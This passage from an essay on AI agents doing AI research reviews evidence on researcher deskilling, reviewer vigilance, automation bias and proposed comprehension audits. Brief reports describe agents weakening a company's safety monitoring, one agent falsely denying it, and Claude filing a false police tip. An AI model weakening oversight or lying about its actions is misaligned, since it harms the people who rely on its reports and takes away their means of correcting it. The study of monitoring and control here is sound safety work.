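Airline pilots are in some ways a closer comparison. According to Margondai and colleagues, research on cockpit automation has found that pilots largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If researchers are similar, then after a year of using agents they might still be able to write a training script but be slower to see why its result looks wrong. That would count against the promotion view, which requires researchers to keep their judgment even if they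 lose some hands-on skill.

### Code that nobody on the team wrote

Knowledge of a particular system is separate from general skill. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to do their work. It reviews 76 blog posts, articles and other accounts, mainly by software practitioners. Many described a gap that grew unnoticed while the code worked and passed its tests, until someone had to change or explain it. Because Tavantzis and colleagues searched for accounts of lost understanding, their review is evidence of what the problem looks like but not of how common it is.

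Some teams knowingly accept the gap. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers reported putting off understanding an agent's code because it already worked. One gave bugs to the AI to analyze and fix, then reran the tests. This approach is reasonable when the tests would catch a bad fix. It would not have helped with recipe B, because the code for that comparison ran without errors.

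*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chatbot. To test their understanding, the experimenters then planted faults in both programs and asked the participants to find them. They had not mentioned this task beforehand, so that nobody would study the code more closely than usual. On average, participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

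That is a modest difference, but each program was a single short function that the participant had produced minutes earlier. The gap might be much larger for months of agents' work on a training system. Oertel and colleagues also summarize an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Students who used a coding agent remembered much less of their code than students who used a chatbot, and were worse at saying what it was for. Other results are less worrying. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major overall difference in understanding among 21 people working with or without AI. Qiao and colleagues studied 15 people and found that those who frequently checked the AI's work understood the code better.

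Tavantzis and colleagues point out that it does no harm for one person not to know something if a colleague does. When people wrote all the code, a team could usually find the author of a puzzling line, unless that person had left. If an agent wrote the line and nobody read it closely, there may be no colleague who understands it. A new agent can explain what the code does, but if no person or agent recorded the reason, it may have to guess why an earlier agent left recipe A on the old default.

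### Directing work one could not perform

Scientists have long directed work they could not do themselves. The head of a biology laboratory may be unable to run its newest microscope, and a physicist may depend on a statistician's analysis. If these people can judge the results, then judging them does not require hands-on experience of every step.

By his count, Schwartz and Claude produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, all of which he says are still being explored and verified. When Claude calls a result in his own field fantastic, Schwartz can tell whether it is, and often it isn't. In other fields, he usually needed an expert to judge. For example, Claude calculated that the mix of tree species in a Panamanian forest changes 4.5 times faster than a theory based on pure chance allows. Schwartz was excited, but the biologist James O'Dwyer expected the result to "be met with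 a shrug by many ecologists", who already knew that the change predicted by the theory was too slow. O'Dwyer then suggested subtracting the theory's prediction from the data and studying what remained, which led to a new model.

Schwartz could direct ecological research without being an ecologist because he could rely on O'Dwyer's judgment. The laboratory head similarly relies on someone who knows the microscope. Judgment and execution can therefore belong to different people, but in both cases a person still knows the work well. If agents replaced the specialists everywhere, a director could only ask other agents.

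People also learn by supervising. Claude was bad at estimating how long a calculation would take, so Schwartz developed his own sense of when to let it continue and when to push for a better method. Researchers may likewise learn where agents tend to go wrong, which they would not have learned from coding by hand.

Compilers offer another argument that people can safely give up low-level skills. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor. Programmers once wrote those instructions themselves in assembly language. Most no longer can, yet they build far larger programs than their predecessors. On this analogy, researchers could forget how to write training code and become better at planning research.

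The compiler analogy works well only when the request specifies everything that matters. A programming language defines what each line means, so a programmer who understands her own code knows what the compiled program will do, apart from rare compiler bugs. A request to compare recipes A and B does not say how carefully to tune recipe A. Even an agent that follows instructions perfectly has to decide that for itself, and its decision can reverse the result. Researchers can probably forget how to convert data from one file format to another without harm, because the output is easy to specify and check, but it is harmful to forget how a weak baseline can distort a comparison.

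AI can also help people learn skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practiced empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a large effect. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a system built for learning gained 0.56 standard deviations more than those who used an ordinary assistant, although the system's advantage over a chatbot set up as a teacher could have been due to chance. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They add that students with calculators still had to work out how to solve the problem, whereas generative AI can do that for them.

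In the coaching trial, the person did the exercise and the AI commented on it, whereas at an AI company the agent does the research because the company wants the result. A researcher could still ask the agent to explain every choice, like the participants who questioned their assistant about Trio, but this would take time that the company might prefer to spend on another experiment.

### Telling harmless loss from harmful loss

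In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) criticize the word "deskilling." They argue that doctors who use a reliable tool practice some skills less and turn their attention to others. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

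Most studies so far tested people with the AI switched off, so they are most relevant to cases where it is absent. An AI company will more often face misleading output, as with the report on recipe B. A researcher who did badly on an unaided coding quiz could still catch the fault in that report with a good search tool, while one who passed could miss it because the report looked convincing.

A company could find out by assigning its researchers at random to two groups. One group would keep running some experiments by hand, and the other would delegate all of them. After six months, both would review the same set of reports with their usual tools and deadlines. Some reports would be sound and others would contain planted faults, including kinds neither group had seen before. If both groups caught the same number of faults and wrongly rejected the same small number of sound reports, any skills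 the second group had lost would not have mattered for this work. Random assignment is important because researchers who choose to keep running experiments may already be more careful.

If the delegating group did worse, the company could give them two weeks of hands-on work and test them again. A full recovery would suggest they were only out of practice, as the Norwegian results might lead one to expect. If they recovered on familiar systems but not on the company's newest one, they would lack knowledge of that system. The company could check this by seeing whether anyone on the team could explain randomly chosen parts of the training code without asking an agent.

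Newcomers need a separate test because today's senior researchers learned the work before agents could do it, like the Anthropic engineer who credited his judgment to learning "the hard way". The senior researchers might do well in such an experiment for years while the people hired after them never reached the same level. By the time the newcomers were senior enough for the difference to matter, many of the people who could have taught them might have left.

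## How well people catch errors in machine work

A researcher who has kept all her skills can still approve a report with a serious fault, perhaps because she has been reading reports since the morning and the last thirty were fine. Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, and they note that little data exists on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Most of what psychologists know about checking comes from other work, such as watching radar screens and reading X-rays.

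### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen missed German submarines that their radar had picked up. The psychologist Norman Mackworth took on the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known laboratory task, people watched a pointer move around a clocklike dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step.

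*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews Mackworth's results and the 75 years of research that followed. In his experiments, people detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company probably can't keep tired reviewers accurate by telling them to be careful. In a later experiment with a similar clock, people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes kept up their performance much better than people who worked straight through.

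Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want to be more certain before they report one. They may also stop looking for a while.

Mackworth's findings are most relevant to people who watch agents in real time, such as someone who approves an agent's actions one after another or monitors a long training run for trouble. His signals lasted only a moment, whereas a reviewer who loses concentration while reading a report can reread the paragraph.

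### Faults that hardly ever appear

Better agents make reviewing harder in one respect, because their errors are rarer and people are worse at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search displays for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

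Suppose a reviewer of research reports followed exactly this pattern. If 500 of 1,000 reports were faulty, she would miss 35 of the faulty ones. If a much better agent wrote the next 1,000 and only ten were faulty, she would miss three. The company is better off with the better agent, but each faulty report is about four times as likely to get past her. If the company measured her detection rate when agents were worse, it would overestimate how much protection she provides.

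Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. The session also differed from an ordinary working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

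Reviewers may miss a particular kind of fault because it is rarer than faults in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, if 2% of agents' reports are wrong but only one in a thousand is wrong because a model's training data included test questions, a reviewer may keep looking for the usual mistakes but stop thinking about that one.

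*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that none was present, but their ability to tell a target from everything else did not reliably change. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. The average effect may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results.

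The effect of rarity was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues' explanation is that nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Mackworth found that feedback helped, but he was measuring decline over a session rather than the effect of rarity. A researcher whose approvals keep turning out well may conclude, like the people in these experiments, that looking hard isn't worth the trouble.

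People may also miss rare errors partly because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for some people and 50% for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group.

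All of these searches take seconds or minutes. Finding an unfair comparison in a research report takes reasoning and possibly hours, so the 30% figure should not be taken as an estimate of what researchers miss. The decision to stop looking is probably the part that applies to research review, since a reviewer also has to make it.

### Deferring to the machine

An agent's report usually contains a recommendation, and people tend to follow recommendations from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this tendency, known as automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists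 a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The AI product did not exist, so the experiment measured how people respond to what they believe is a machine's advice. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, but that could lead people to trust it more and follow its mistakes more often, so the effect in practice might be larger or smaller.

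*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* was a smaller study, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. In some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, that was not there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. With only 30 readings per group, this is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false markings. But experience helped in both studies, which makes any loss of skill among researchers more serious.

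The radiologists could also see the scan itself. A researcher may have only the agent's account of an experiment, with nothing to compare it to. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 published systems for automating research. They found that 83% had public code, but only 38% had public execution logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), which are needed to reproduce a run. AI companies have their own agents' logs, so their researchers can check an agent's account against them if they have time.

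### Policies that assume people can check

Governments have often relied on a human check to make an algorithm acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of which were laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others go further, as in Washington State, which requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

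Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms. The vast majority of that research suggested that people cannot reliably do what the policies require. He argues that the policies can leave the public worse off, because officials feel safe adopting a faulty algorithm if a person will check it. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the blame can fall on a junior employee who had little chance of catching it.

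Green would let governments use algorithms with human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and have its case reviewed and approved by the public. The same burden of proof would be reasonable for an AI company. If it says that people judge its agents' results, it should be able to say what share of the faults those people find.

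Green's evidence comes mainly from courts, police departments and welfare agencies, where officials decide individual cases with software built by others. AI researchers understand their tools much better than these officials do. Green also uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. That includes approving an agent's report but not choosing a research program, so his review has little bearing on whether people can still set the direction of research.

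### Where people and AI did better together

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study at Google DeepMind in which people and an AI system both checked facts in AI-written answers. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either set alone.

Giving the human raters an AI assistant improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. A company could similarly give the reviewer of the report on recipe B the settings and raw scores first, and show her the agent's recommendation only after she has formed an opinion.

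The gain is small if people rarely catch what the AI misses. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that simply combining human and AI judgments across a wider range of tasks gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have added at most 8.9 points. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining judgments works only if people and AI make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference. A person who knows something missing from the agent's records is more likely to make different errors from the AI, but somebody still has to work out which reports to send her.

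### Code review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can't watch researchers check work inside the leading companies, but they can see code reviews in open-source projects. A programmer proposes a change, and before it joins the main code, other people can approve it or comment on particular lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026 by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, includes an analysis of such reviews at 224 organizations with notable AI projects. The analysis compares the first three months of 2024, before programmers made much use of coding agents, with October 2025 to June 2026.

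In June 2026, people still reviewed about 80% of code changes with no detected AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024, and 71% of those with detected AI use. The rate of review comments fell much further, from 3.96 per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.82 on changes without detected AI use and 1.44 on changes with it in June 2026.

Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but only a fifth in June 2026. Some of that drop came from projects new to the data. In projects active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the changes in June.

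The number of comments is an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. A reviewer may read a change closely and leave no comment because nothing is wrong, and a careless reviewer may still comment on a variable name. The count leaves out the written summary of a review and anything people discussed elsewhere. It also treats machine-generated files as ordinary code, although reviewers have little reason to read them. Some programmers may have had an AI tool fix small problems before anyone else looked. The group without detected AI use almost certainly includes some AI-written code, because several popular tools leave no trace.

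Much of the decline comes from the size of the changes. Based on the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026, while comments per change fell by about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments.

Reviewers may have lost little if the extra length comes from generated files, but if it is code that somebody should understand, they are spreading slightly less attention over far more material. The second explanation is probably at least partly right, since the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues consider the figures only suggestive, and use them to argue for audits of whether researchers understand their own work. They also caution that private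 research at the leading companies differs from open-source development in many ways.

### Twenty hours of review

The share of code a person can review shrinks as output grows. Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours a week and needs half an hour to read each change properly, so she can read 40 changes a week. If her team produces 100, she reads 40% of them. If output then grows eightfold, as merged code per engineer did at Anthropic, she reads 40 of 800, or 5%.

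Suppose also that she catches 70% of the faults in the changes she reads, and that the changes she doesn't read are just as likely to contain faults. With 100 changes, she catches 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%, of all the faults. With 800, she catches 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5%, even though she is just as skilled and careful as before.

An automated reviewer can read all 800. Anthropic tested one on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had led to incidents. The company's checks at the time had missed those bugs, so the estimate gives some indication of what a machine can add to human review. But the estimate comes from past website bugs, and research errors may be harder to spot.

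If the automated reviewer catches a third of the faults regardless of whether the person catches them, a fault escapes only when both miss it. The share that they catch together is

1 − (1 − human share) × (1 − 1/3)

| | 100 changes a week | 800 changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the person reads | 40 | 40 |
| Faults caught by the person alone | 28% | 3.5% |
| Faults caught with the automated reviewer | 52% | 36% |
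| Faults that escape both, if one change in ten is faulty | about 5 | about 51 |

The automated reviewer helps a great deal, especially at the higher volume. But it would catch 33% of the faults without human help, so the person adds about 19 percentage points when there are 100 changes and only about 2 when there are 800. She reviews her 40 changes as well as before, but with 800 changes the company would catch almost as many faults without her.

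She now misses about 51 faults each week, compared with about 7 when she worked alone on 100 changes. The agents would have to introduce faults about a seventh as often to bring that back to 7. Agents are improving quickly and might manage that, but she would be more likely to miss the remaining faults because they would be rarer.

The calculation depends most on how independent the automated reviewer is from the agent that wrote the code. Companies often use the same model, or a close relative, for both. If the agent made a comparison unfair because it didn't detect the problem, a reviewer with the same training may not detect it either. In the extreme case, the automated reviewer misses every fault, and the shares caught fall back to 28% and 3.5%. They could fall further, because the person now sees "no problems found" at the top of each change. If that halved her detection rate, the two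 of them would catch only 14% and 1.75%, less than she would catch without the automated reviewer.

An automated reviewer that makes the same errors as the person is much less of a problem. Suppose it catches a third of the faults, all of which she would also have caught if she had read the change. Together they would still catch 48% of the faults at the lower volume and 35% at the higher one, because it reads the changes that she never opens. A company that wants a useful second reviewer should therefore worry mostly about how much that reviewer resembles the author.

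The person could also choose which changes to read. If the 40 she picked out of 800 contained half of all the faults, she would catch 35% of the faults alone, about as many as she and the automated reviewer would catch together if she picked at random. To pick that well, she would need a good idea of where agents go wrong, or software that could predict it. She could instead spend her 20 hours reading all 800 changes for 90 seconds each, and the company could then report that a person had reviewed every change. The 80% review rate in the open-source projects could also include many such cursory reviews, so the fall in comments deserves attention despite its problems as evidence.

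### What each researcher would catch in the recipe report

Several different faults could have produced recipe B's advantage of 1.5 points. The three researchers who might receive the report would probably notice different ones:

| Fault | Researcher who did part of the work | Researcher who chose the question | Researcher who only approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A ran with an old default learning rate | Probably catches it, because A's score looks too low | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
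| The test used short questions instead of long programming jobs | May miss it if she always uses that test | Probably catches it | Misses it unless the report states the purpose |
| The gap is no larger than the variation between two runs | Probably catches it if she has repeated runs herself | Misses it unless he asks for repeat runs | Catches it only if a checklist requires repeat runs |
| Test questions slipped into recipe B's training data | Probably misses it if she worked only on A | Misses it | Misses it |
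| A chart contradicts the text | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

The leaked test questions could easily get past all three, because the only visible sign is the good score everyone hoped for. A second agent could quickly search the training data for the questions if someone thought to ask. It would be less reliable for catching the old learning rate, because if it is a copy of the first agent, it may also accept the default.

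Saying that the first researcher "probably catches" the error also assumes that she is reading under good conditions. By the fortieth report of the week, she may not bother to compare recipe A's score with the one she remembers. If agents have left an old default in place only once in the past year, she has little reason to expect it again. Because the report recommends recipe B, she may decide that she has misremembered the score. She has only her memory to rely on, and many of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment accepted a wrong suggestion even with the evidence in front of them.

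She also has time to check only five of the week's fifty reports properly. If she caught 70% of the weak baselines in those five, she would catch about 7% of the week's total. An approver who knew much less but skimmed all fifty reports and noticed 10% of the weak baselines would catch slightly more.

An experienced researcher with fifty reports to check can use what she knows without spending four hours on each. She could look up only the baseline score in each report, which might take a minute, and read further where a score seemed wrong. An approver who doesn't know what the scores should be can't do this. The researcher's experience is most valuable here for quickly deciding which reports to spend four hours on.

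### Who noticed, and how long it took

AI companies have to check what agents do as well as what they report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures in a model built for long tasks, which the company's tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI noticed the failures during limited internal use and paused access to the model until it had built new tests and better monitoring.

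In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI must have had other evidence to know that the denial was false. A reviewer who relied on the agent's report would have had no reason to look further.

In July 2026, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's account from October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so the police had little reason to trace it and complain. A false research finding inside an AI company has no outside recipient who could complain. If the company's own reviewers miss it, the next chance to notice may come when a model built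 on it fails to perform as expected.

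## Ways to keep judgment with researchers

An AI company may discover that nobody understood a result only after the result has caused trouble. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes finding out sooner by having auditors question the people responsible for a sample of the company's work.

### How a comprehension audit works

The auditors first choose a contribution, which is a substantial piece of research or engineering, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions or a change to a training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it. Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a sharp drop in review comments. They study the code, results and history before they notify the team, then hold the meeting before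 anyone has time to cram.

The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last ninety minutes. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyze anything or compose answers. Because the auditors want to know what the team understood when it accepted the work, members must say if they learned something afterward. Someone on the team must be able to answer each important question, but no one person has to answer them all.

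Bodkin and colleagues set three tiers of required understanding:

- Deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced the work.
- Familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- Limited understanding of the AI model's inner workings, which nobody in the field can fully explain.

The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then stop developing the contribution and pause all releases that depend on it, including internal ones, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. Failures must not count against anyone in performance reviews.

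In a fictional example, a team has built a tool that runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the best model. The team lead explains the design well and says that the tool excludes any run that stops early, but the code actually gives those runs the median score of the others. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody on the team knows whether one ever has. The team fails to understand how its own tool handles unfinished runs, although colleagues had reviewed every code change.

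A researcher who accepted the report on recipe B without knowing that recipe A used an old default would probably fail too. But one who knew about the default and thought it harmless might pass, because under the grading rules errors of scientific judgment lead to advice rather than failure. In a second fictional example, an engineer passes despite having discarded an odd result without a good reason. Bodkin and colleagues grade this way because they want a clear signal of lost understanding and don't want people to hide mistakes. Those are good reasons, but as a result the audits protect the knowledge that judgment depends on and do little about bad judgment.

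### How many audits a company would need

Suppose that for a share f of a company's contributions, nobody responsible understands the work well enough. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − f, and n of them all pass with probability (1 − f)^n. For a probability P of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

1 − (1 − f)^n = P, which gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

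With a failure rate of 10% and a 90% chance of detection, n is −2.303 / −0.105, or about 21.9, so the company needs 22 audits. As a check, 0.9^22 is about 0.098, so 22 audits would find at least one failure 90.2% of the time. With 21 audits, the chance would be 89.1%. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers of audits:

| Failure rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
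| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors always recognize a team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognized only half of such teams, a true failure rate of 10% would look like 5%, and the company would need 45 audits instead of 22.

Even a well-run audit program would find few of the contributions that nobody understood. If a company had 1,000 contributions and nobody understood 100 of them, 22 random audits would find about two. That could alert the company to a general decline, but most of the other 98 would go into use unless people studied their work more carefully in case it was audited. Bodkin and colleagues expect that they would, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

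They estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Not counting the auditors' introduction to the company and its systems, it would use roughly 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of company staff time, or about seven staff hours per audit. Researchers would need more time than this to understand work that auditors might never choose. At four hours a report, a team that accepts fifty reports a week would need 200 hours a week, or five people working full time.

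No AI company has piloted these audits, so there is no direct evidence that they work. The proposed pilot would measure how often auditors agree on a grade. It would not require the company to pause anything, so it could not show whether a company would hold back an important release. If every team passed, the company couldn't tell whether its researchers understood their work or the audits were too easy.

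### Setting a minimum and measuring what people catch

The audits build on a proposal by Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. Under the proposal, anyone responsible for an AI system's work must be able to find its unsupported steps, reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and recognize when the work should stop. Being good at one of these does not make up for being bad at another. A software engineer, for example, would have to diagnose a planted bug without AI help, but wouldn't have to remember a programming language's syntax.

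Lin and colleagues also say that when someone falls below the minimum, an institution can change the tools, narrow the person's role, add a second reviewer or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it. If the job makes understanding impossible, the people who designed it should be accountable. This would address Green's concern that the blame can fall on junior employees.

They call the minimum a threshold because they think oversight collapses abruptly below it. They illustrate this with a diagram rather than data, and they do not say where the threshold lies for any particular job. The decline could also be gradual, as in the earlier calculation, where the reviewer caught a steadily smaller share of faults as agents produced more code. If so, a company would still need a minimum, but it would have to set one based on how much risk it was willing to accept.

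The executive who approves a model's release may not have helped build it, so a test of the builders would not cover that executive. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that the decision-maker write a statement explaining why their understanding is sufficient, including what they don't understand and whether it matters. Assessors would then test whether the person could explain the safety case, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but nobody has taken the tests.

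Chan and colleagues propose measurements that a company could take continuously. One uses software to record how researchers divide their time between activities such as designing experiments, analyzing results and reviewing AI output. A sharp fall in time spent on analysis would be an early warning. But the software would miss thinking done away from a screen, and researchers might reasonably object to being watched.

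Time spent on review is also a poor guide to its quality. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the outputs, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

Another of Chan and colleagues' measures would count the defects that reviewers miss. A company would take random samples of agents' code, analyses and monitoring logs, and record who or what reviewed each one, which defects were found, and when. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. It also depends on someone eventually finding the missed defects. If reviewers caught 30 defects and another 10 were found later, the reviewers would appear to have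 caught 75%. If 60 more were never found, the true figure would be 30%.

Planting faults avoids this problem because the company knows how many there are. If reviewers found 14 of 20 planted faults, they would probably catch about 70% of similar ones, though with such a small sample the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. Chan and colleagues suggest a version in which an AI system is told to try to sabotage experiments in a test environment.

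Bodkin and colleagues object that such measures don't include a level at which a company has to stop. A company could easily add one, for example by refusing to adopt new findings whenever its reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted faults. Obeying the rule shortly before a release would be harder.

### What nuclear plants and airlines do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor operators to pass a written examination and an operating test, and to requalify regularly. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licenses active. Bodkin and colleagues cite the standards for these examinations and for certifying pilots as models for their audit reports.

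It is hard to tell how much the examinations improve safety, because every American power reactor has licensed operators, which leaves no unlicensed group for comparison. Examiners can also ask questions with known answers because engineers understand reactors well enough to write them, an advantage AI auditors would lack because nobody can fully explain why a large AI model behaves as it does.

The shift requirement may be easier to borrow, since it makes recent practice part of being qualified. An AI company could let people approve training recipes only if they had run an experiment themselves in the past three months. Aviation shows why the company would have to choose the practice carefully. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it was concerned that heavy use of automation was eroding their skills. But Margondai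 and colleagues noted that pilots mostly keep their manual skills anyway. An hour of hand flying in good weather may therefore do little to help them diagnose failures.

A company could make the same mistake by asking researchers to write a training script by hand every month. It would probably help more to have them diagnose a known fault in an old experiment, much as airlines stage equipment failures in simulators. Half a day a month is about 2.5% of their working time. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI, so modest practice might be enough for experienced researchers. It would be less likely to help newcomers who had never learned the skill.

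### Limiting the work to what people can review

Even a skilled researcher can't read 800 code changes a week if she has time for 40. If the company accepted only 40, she could read them all, but the company would give up 95% of what its agents could produce. A company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to that.

Limiting the findings that go into the next model would cost a company less than limiting experiments. Agents could run as many experiments as the company could afford, but each researcher could accept only as many findings as they had time to check, perhaps five a week. The researcher would need to know how many other findings the agents had considered, because the best of many results is often partly luck. The limit should be set in hours of review, because teams could get around a limit on the number of findings by submitting larger ones.

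Nobody appears to have tested such a limit in AI research. The evidence for it is indirect, mainly that review comments fell as open-source projects produced more code. A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research would also reduce the volume of work. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, favors such caps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), though his aim is to slow AI progress, not to help reviewers keep up.

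The main objection to volume limits is that they delay useful work, including safety research. A company could exempt work whose faults are harmless or easy to detect, such as internal dashboards and code with thorough tests. It would need to be stricter about training recipes, evaluations and the systems that monitor agents, where a fault can go unnoticed and affect everything built afterward.

### Whole problems instead of approval queues

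*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) points out that in many processes with a "human in the loop", the person's only job is to approve or reject an agent's output. A company could instead give each researcher a whole problem to solve, such as how to train models that can keep working on long programming jobs.

The researcher would choose the comparison between recipes A and B, run the baseline herself, leave most of the other runs to agents, and interpret the results. She would then know both what recipe A usually scores and what the test is supposed to measure. In the earlier example, two people each knew only one of these things, and neither would have caught both faults.

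Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, passes on Geoffrey Litt's advice to "understand to participate", which means understanding an agent's code well enough to keep contributing to the work. On this view, understanding helps a researcher think of the next experiment as well as notice faults in the last one, so even a company that cared only about better models would have a reason to pay for that understanding.

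Earlier automation offers some evidence that workers can keep judgment without making the work worse. The bank clerks who took over whole accounts gave better service, and machine shops that let production workers write programs were no less efficient. However, neither the clerks nor the production workers used machines that could do almost every part of their job.

Each researcher would handle fewer projects and might become too attached to her own. The company would need somebody from another project, preferably with similar hands-on experience, to check important findings, and this check would take still more time.

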